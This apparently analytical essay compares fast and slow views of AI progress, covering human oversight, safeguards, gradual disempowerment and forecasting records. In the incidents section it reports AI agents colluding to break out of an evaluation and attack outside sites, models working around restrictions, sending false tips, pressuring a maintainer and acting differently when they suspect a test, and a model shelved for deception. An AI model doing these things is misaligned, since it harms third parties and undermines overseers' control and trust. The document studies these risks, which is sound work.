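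*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Claude supplied the idea Alpöge considers decisive. An older method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov proves a similar hypothesis for certain curves by building polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "many times over", so Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. The chain gets longer as the proof deals with more primes.

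After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Maier reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge drafted a version in ordinary prose with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it.

People did very little of the line-by-line checking. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Volunteers ran several independent checking programs, but they also had to read the formal definitions themselves to confirm that the theorem being proved was really the Riemann hypothesis. This took fairly little work because human mathematicians had already written the definitions into Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

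People still have to understand the proof if they want to use its ideas elsewhere. In late November, Maier wrote that nobody could explain it from end to end. A version that appeared on 25 November has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Mathematicians now have much less to read, though a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand.

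Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim for the route he and Claude took. The second claim remains untested, because nobody has reported giving the same model the problem many times without an expert.

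An earlier partial result, which Anthropic published in August, gives some reason for doubt. Claude found it after a staff member, Jared Sumner, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. According to the software company MindStudio's summary of Anthropic's account, Sumner is not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. Claude still improved on the best result that people had achieved. It then recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and Alpöge and a colleague examined how the result related to earlier research.

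The August result was far easier than a full proof, so it doesn't show that encouragement would have been enough in November. But the two cases suggest that AI no longer needed people to guide it through some original mathematics, and that an expert still made a difference on the hardest problem.

Marcus also argues that mathematics is a special case, because hundreds or even thousands of people spent years building Mathlib, and neither medicine nor business has anything like it. Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to carry over from mathematics to anything that can "definitely" be tested, including some of the work of building better AI. Williams and Yudkowsky could both be right,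 because there is no definite test of a wedding plan.

### Is the human part a moving boundary?

Proponents of the fast view can accept this account of late 2026 and still expect it to become outdated. People used to write the code and now specify and check it, but in a few years AI might do the specifying and checking too. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic whom Werdmuller quotes, thinks it "very likely that pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Werdmuller disagrees and expects AI to create some jobs and remove others.

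History supports part of the fast view's reply. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on what will remain for people to do describes earlier attempts to draw a fixed line between human and machine work. Economists thought machines could do only routine work whose rules people could state, because nobody could program knowledge that people can't put into words. Others have expected tasks that need social intelligence to stay with people. Technology has repeatedly crossed such lines. Narayanan's line between specifiable tasks and the work that connects them resembles the one around routine work, so it may not last either.

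In the clinic example, a person currently finds out that receptionists keep changes on paper. An agent with access to the clinic's phone calls and messages might notice the mismatch sooner than a visiting developer would, without anyone first defining that as a task. But the clinic might not give an agent that much access, and patients might object even if the agent were very good.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. However, their argument assumes that people, or at least people working with AI, will make the harder decisions better than AI alone, which an endless supply of decisions doesn't guarantee. Even if that assumption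 holds, a company may need far fewer people to choose its strategy than it once needed to write its code.

Accountability is a more lasting reason for people to keep a role, because it doesn't depend on people being more capable than AI. A court can hold a company or its director responsible even if AI made every decision. But one director can be responsible for thousands of decisions, so accountability could preserve a human role without saving many jobs.

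Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI need not develop towards replacing people. They think too much research aims at full automation and that developers could instead build more systems that help people and AI work well together. In his keynote, Narayanan looked forward to a human and AI "co-superintelligence" and expected future jobs to be radically different. How long people stay useful could therefore depend partly on what developers decide to build. But a firm will choose a collaborative system over full automation only if it works better or costs less, or if customers or the law require it.

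### What would show that the role is lasting?

Current employment figures can't distinguish between the two views, because people would still be working at this stage under either one. Repeating the GitHub study with each new generation of models would be more informative. If people remain the bottleneck in deciding and delivering, developers should produce many more lines of code without releasing much more software. If releases start to catch up while developers spend less time on each one, AI is taking over deciding and delivering too. Researchers would also have to check that the releases were still useful and safe.

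Mathematics allows a more direct experiment, in which researchers give the same unsolved problems to a model working alone, a model with a non-expert who only encourages it, and a model with a specialist. The specialists' role is probably durable if they help the next few models as much as they help current ones, but probably temporary if their advantage shrinks with each model. The researchers would need to report every failure, because readers can't tell from a famous success like Alpöge's how many similar attempts failed.

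Companies could also record how often human reviewers change the AI's work and whether the changes improve it. A low rate of corrections could mean the AI rarely makes mistakes or the reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Planting a few known errors would help distinguish the two. If reviewers catch the planted errors but find almost nothing else, the company has little practical reason to keep paying for the review.

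Pay is another clue. If people who can specify and check AI's work become the scarce part of production, their wages should rise as AI makes the other parts cheaper. Falling wages and weaker hiring during a boom in useful software would instead suggest that AI is replacing them. Wages also respond to recessions and to how many people train for a job, so a year or two of data wouldn't be enough to tell.

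It would also help to compare work that legally requires a person's approval with similar work that doesn't. People are probably still adding value if firms keep them involved even when the law doesn't require it. But if firms remove them wherever the law allows, the human role will last only as long as the law requires it.

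## Would gradual progress keep people in control?

Proponents of the slow view expect gradual progress to make AI easier to control. If AI spreads gradually, its problems appear while they are still small, so people have time to fix the system, stop using it or change the law. As long as the work needs people, someone can also notice a problem and step in. Narayanan therefore calls the human bottleneck "a good thing", provided there is also enough investment in human understanding and in methods for controlling AI.

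In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss where such warnings come from. A travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failures, and many customers won't want to be test subjects. A company therefore learns about most kinds of wrong booking from its first few thousand customers, before it has millions. This process is good at catching common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. A failure that happens once in ten million bookings has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the first 10,000.

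Narayanan has become more cautious about how far this argument extends. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, the technology publisher O'Reilly quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual slow patterns. By September 2026 he thought the argument might fail under full recursive self-improvement, since it would remove the human bottleneck. It could also make warnings useless, because systems would change before people had learned from earlier failures.

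### Ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely on the bottleneck alone to keep people in control. They would also use audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, limits on access and fail-safes, according to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their essay. Other industries developed such measures for dangerous machines, like the railway signals that keep two trains off the same stretch of track. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a common method called functional safety assessment, in which engineers systematically examine how a system could fail and use the results to design a safer one.

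| Safeguard | Familiar example | What it depends on when the system is an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Outside accountants examine a company's books | Records that a person can follow |
| Monitoring | Alarms call operators to a fault in a power station | Someone who responds in time |
| Limited permissions | A bank clerk can approve loans only up to a set amount | Limits that the AI cannot get around |
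| Circuit breaker | A stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall | A measurable sign that something is going wrong |
| Fail-safe | A train's brakes engage when they lose air pressure | A safe state to return to |

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and repairs them afterwards. Limited permissions can prevent harm, while an audit usually finds it later. That is good enough for a billing error, but little help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

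Narayanan argued in a podcast interview that an AI system's power depends partly on its environment, which "is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). This is the basis for relying on permissions and fail-safes. But unlike a train at a red signal, an AI agent trying to finish a task may look for a way around a restriction. Engineers can still make the restriction strong enough, as they do against human intruders, but experience with trains and lifts doesn't show how hard that will be.

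Computer security is a closer precedent, which Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Attackers had a large advantage for a while after worms first spread across the internet, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders responded with better updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years and have become an important part of the defence.

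This is a real case of warning followed by correction, though Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it was painful. They also acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the American government has done little to strengthen society's defences. This is awkward for the slow view, because if institutions take decades to adopt AI, some of the same institutions will still have to respond to AI's dangers much sooner.

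### Losing influence by small steps

People could lose control even if no safeguard failed. In the conference paper *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment* and regard it as a threat to humanity's future. They argue that it could happen without a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated takeover by AI.

The argument starts from why large systems, such as governments and companies, serve people at all. Voters and consumers have some direct control over them, but these systems also depend on people's work, which gives people influence beyond their formal rights. A government that mistreats its population risks strikes, lost taxes and soldiers who refuse orders.

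Suppose AI companies come to pay 80% of a country's taxes, while machines do most of the work in its offices, factories and army. Citizens can still vote, but strikes no longer put much pressure on the government. When the companies' interests conflict with the citizens', officials have a strong reason to favour the companies. Some states that rely on oil revenue already neglect their people in this way, and a few writers call the AI version the "intelligence curse".

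Culture could change in a similar way. A belief that leaves a community unable to feed itself cannot last long, because the community shrinks or gives it up. AI could keep producing and spreading such a belief even without healthy, productive followers. Kulveit and colleagues think the changes would reinforce one another. Companies could use their wealth to influence politics, governments could encourage automation to keep up with rivals, and AI-written media could make these changes seem sensible.

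*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relates this to three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by becoming the main influence on the future. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without domination, so people watching for rebellious AI could miss it entirely.

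*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to regain their influence. A hospital that lets AI plan its treatments can reverse that decision as long as it still employs doctors who know how to plan them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing workers with AI uses up this reserve of expertise. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money at once, but in fifteen years it may have no experienced staff who could check the AI or work without it.

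### How convincing is the argument?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual loss of human control as the default outcome, even if developers learn to make AI that does what they and its users want. Tom Davidson is much more sceptical in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if people stop earning wages, the owners of capital will still receive income, and AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn money themselves, he adds, governments can tax it heavily and give the proceeds to people. He also argues that people with money will keep deciding which films, books and ideas sell.

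Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, because few people own much capital. But he can't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, as long as their AIs told them the truth. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, a future in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

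Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can. They also doubt that formal power will continue to give people real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because British kings lost power through open conflict rather than by small steps that nobody noticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688.

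Davidson's point about timing supports the slow view more directly. He argues that a coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but people would understand a gradual loss of influence better as it went on and could use AI to help reverse it. He adds that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI were wiser than people and acted in their interests.

In trying to strengthen the opposing case, he describes how the warnings might fail. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries competing fiercely. People come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down bad news. They then dismiss careful studies showing that their AIs mislead them about the future, and too few people want to act on the information available.

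Even if Davidson is right about the likelier outcome, most people would lose control. A few dozen executives and officials might remain in charge of AI while everyone else depended on their goodwill. Humans would still control AI in a narrow sense, but this outcome would destroy the democratic control that Narayanan and Kapoor hope to protect.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out the ways people push back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens people's loss of influence, but not the opposition that would slow it. Workers who expect to lose their livelihoods can organise, vote or refuse to use AI, and local opponents have already stopped some American data centres. Jedlička thinks the anticipation of advanced AI will cause serious social conflict, possibly before such AI exists. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in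 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also deny that AGI promises a bureaucracy without people.

Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people would steadily lose power without interruption. However, resistance can fail, and strikes lose their force as employers need fewer workers. Gradual disempowerment is therefore better seen as a plausible danger than as the default outcome. Slow change alone is not enough to keep people in control, because they also need some leverage to act on a warning.

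### Will people keep checking?

Competition can lead businesses to drop human checks long before AI takes over whole institutions. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A human review costs $2 per case, and each mistake costs the shop $50. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases, a review that catches every mistake saves the shop $5 per case on average, so the shop keeps it. When the error rate falls to 2%, the review saves only $1 and the shop drops it. But if each mistake also costs a customer $100, the $2 review would prevent an average of $3 in combined losses. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that unreliable AI is bad for business, but a business has less reason to prevent mistakes when other people pay for them.

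AI may also change people's judgement while they are still involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but let AI distort their values, they could win business from people who work unaided. Important work would then move away from what people actually value, even though every team included a person.

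People who do keep checking may stop doing it well. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists graded 50 breast scans on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

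The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Part of the gap may be because correct suggestions helped, and radiologists may take less care in an experiment than they would with patients. Still, even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the machine's mistakes, which a human reviewer is there to catch.

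*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), a laboratory study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, tested how steady reliability affects people's monitoring of automation. Participants did simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Employers could therefore keep human checks useful by giving reviewers time and varied work, but that costs money, and employers often adopt AI to save money.

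Legal requirements don't solve this by themselves. Hallsworth complains in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the European Union's AI Act expects people to prevent harm without ensuring that they have the skills, attention or motivation. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but no law can make those supervisors keep looking closely after a long run of correct recommendations.

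### What did the incidents of 2026 reveal?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

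In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They report that the safety community largely sees the incidents as a crisis for alignment. A security engineer would ask why the agents could reach the outside world, while an alignment researcher would ask why they attacked once they could. Both questions matter. OpenAI could have contained these agents better, but containment has to be much stronger if hundreds of agents cooperate to get past it.

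The slow spread of AI offered no protection, because the agents were still being tested. The warning also came late. OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May, but the details became public only in September. Prompt disclosure could have given Hugging Face about two months to prepare. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* uses the RubyGems case and a June breach of an Australian government health portal to show the risk of underreporting, and finds important gaps even in Europe's reporting rules.

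In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

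How much safety people get from gradual change depends on how quickly they notice problems as well as on how quickly AI improves. A two-month delay in noticing a problem would be short in most industries. In *AI 2027*, however, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one takes about three months, so the same delay would use up most of the time for correcting a mistake.

Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. People who hold the slow view expect this kind of correction. The suspension reduces one danger, but companies can't apply it everywhere because agents doing real work often need internet access.

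Another July incident shows why future warnings may be harder to interpret. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may have better values, or they may behave differently when they think nobody is testing them.

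A human check did work at OpenAI in September, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model fell short of the company's standards. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

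OpenAI had tests that revealed a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a standard to compare the results with, and people who could stop the release and were willing to accept the consequences. Nobody had to approve each of the model's actions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for well-chosen checks over constant review. But a decision about release controls only what reaches customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

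The slow view's claim that problems give warning has held up best, since these incidents came to light before anything catastrophic happened. Its claim that people will use the warnings holds only in part, because some of the disclosures took months and the fixes so far are narrow. Its claim that people stay in control because AI still needs their work is the weakest. OpenAI and Anthropic still needed people throughout their research, but this did not prevent the incidents or ensure that anyone noticed them quickly. A deliberate check by people with the authority to act on it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could keep or abandon such checks whether or not AI still needed human help.

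## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

How much time people have to correct mistakes depends on how fast AI improves and spreads. Both sides have been forecasting that speed for years, and enough of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened to judge how well each side has done.

### How can a forecast be scored?

The *Brier score* is the standard measure for forecasts that give probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

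A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Several forecasts with stated probabilities are a better test. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists ten predictions for the year, five about tasks the author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing and five about harder tasks at about 20%. If those probabilities are right, we should expect AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

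A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how far a forecast missed its deadline. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions and marked four as missed. One was Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic, where he is chief executive, passed that level in its own code in 2026. Another was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, but their number is still growing.

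Forecasts about AI's capabilities, the speed of research, revenue and the wider economy need separate scores, because the same people can do well on one and badly on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's survey forecasts for 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

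### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were a mix of experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The organisers rewarded accuracy and asked participants to try to persuade one another.

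On one question, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics competition for secondary-school students. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42. The two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

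Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar misses to the Olympiad on three language and mathematics benchmarks. Across all four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses them. They were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

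Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were easy to predict this way because they concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The rule is still a useful standard for AI forecasts, since a forecaster who claims special insight should at least do better than it.

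### Surprises since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. By his reckoning, people would have forecast well if they had expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

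| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
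| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most other forecasters did, but he still thought models would not reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He attributes much of his error to this choice, because the faster trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and at that rate a model at 10% will soon be at 20%, not 12%.

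"Almost everyone" is slightly too strong, because the 421 people in the earlier survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath for 2025 and too optimistic about one coding benchmark. But hardly anyone foresaw the progress on famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 4% a year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Sixteen months after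 Schmidt's prediction, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list.

Many respondents to the 2025 survey assumed AI companies' revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

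Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

### How have the best-known accounts done?

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year up to 2026, working forwards from the present. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 19 of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous and seven as wrong. The share that was fully correct fell from seven of nine in the first year to seven of 16 in the third. The overall result is still impressive for a story that was not written as a list of separate predictions, although one person judged what counted as correct.

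Astral Codex Ten points out some of Kokotajlo's errors. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that he was much better at forecasting the technology than its social effects.

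*AI 2027* is harder to grade, because its most important predictions are about next year. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with actual progress in 2025 on several measures, and the results varied. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which of two curves one uses. There are two because the original graph contained an error. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

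The scenario was one of the most aggressive forecasts published, yet it underestimated revenue, and by more as time went on. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

The speed-up of research is the most important part of *AI 2027*'s forecast and has been the hardest to score. In February 2026, its authors considered the speed-up behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping a year earlier. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, they considered it ahead. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders can hardly grade the forecast when specialists disagree this much about the current speed-up.

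A similar fast-timeline essay from 2024, *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its eight main predictions on track, two still open and two too early to grade. It marked the remaining prediction, that openly available models would become less important, as clearly wrong.

*AI as Normal Technology* makes far fewer predictions that can be checked yet. Its main claim, that transformation will take decades, cannot be proved wrong before the 2030s. The economy's performance so far is consistent with both that claim and most fast-timeline forecasts. The essay also gives no numerical forecasts of revenue, benchmark scores or the pace of AI research, so nobody can yet compare Narayanan and Kapoor's accuracy with Kokotajlo's.

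One prediction in the essay is easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple software. This now looks doubtful. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes AI systems built for forecasting, including one whose developer said it had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, believes the developers he met. But people with the best results are the most likely to talk about them, and a program can profit by trading quickly against careless bettors. Comparing AI systems with well-equipped human teams on the same questions would test the prediction more fairly.

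### What do forecasters expect now?

| Forecasters | Date | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | Full automation of work | 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
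| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Transformation of the economy | No date, but decades |

The panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since 2025. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median chance of this happening before 2100 as 80%. The 2050 date leaves out the other 20%, so someone who held both median views would reach even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s.

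The same experts expect large effects sooner than those dates suggest. On average they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. They may think AI could have that much influence before it can do nearly every office job, or they may not have checked their two answers against each other.

Some of the panel's forecasts soon looked out of date. The survey opened on 20 April 2026 and asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel also gave its AGI dates before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members might well give earlier dates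 today.

The panel's answers are also easy to misread. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected when the institute reported a 23% probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. The panel had asked its members what share of them would later choose that description, and the institute corrected the wording. Forecasting what other people will say is different from forecasting AI progress itself, though the result is easier to settle.

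Forecasters on both sides have changed their minds, mostly towards faster change. In mid-2025, the most common view among superforecasters on the panel was that AI would be the technology of the decade, comparable to credit cards. By spring 2026, it was that AI would be the technology of the century, comparable to electricity. The published AI researchers' date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Lifland changed his mind most abruptly. In August 2026, his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was January 2030. Twelve weeks later, he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

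If forecasters took full account of what they knew, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. A long run of moves to earlier dates suggests that the panel adjusted too little each time and that its dates may still be too late. This reasoning applies less to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have moved their dates in both directions.

### Does a good record justify trust in the next forecast?

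Fast-timeline forecasts of AI capabilities have clearly been more accurate so far than slow-progress ones. Even Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, accepts this. Anyone who still expects AI to stall on well-defined problems has to explain why that expectation was so often wrong between 2022 and 2026.

Many of the missed forecasts share a cause, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses would. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that progress would return to its slower trend would have been wrong about FrontierMath, programming benchmarks and time horizons.

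The comparison is also biased toward well-known forecasts. People know Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario partly because it turned out well, and few people go back to the scenarios that didn't. With enough forecasters, some will do well by luck. His scenario got too many details right for luck to be the main explanation, but we should still expect his later forecasts to do somewhat worse.

Short-term accuracy has also been little help in judging whose long-term forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk that AI or other threats would cause a catastrophe by 2100. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Both results come from limited data, but they give no reason to believe someone's date for superintelligence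 just because that person correctly predicted last year's benchmark scores.

Forecasting takeoff is different because most of the fast side's successes came from expecting a trend to continue, whereas an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating well beyond it. METR's report is the only direct evidence so far, and it surprised both sides. Todd had looked for signs of acceleration in spring 2026 and concluded that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to accelerate progress. He suggested watching whether Mythos Preview could complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, but at that success rate it managed only tasks about half as long. That test showed no acceleration, yet METR found one at Anthropic in November. METR's result fits the fast side's general view better, but even that side's forecasters had thought such a large speed-up very unlikely so soon.

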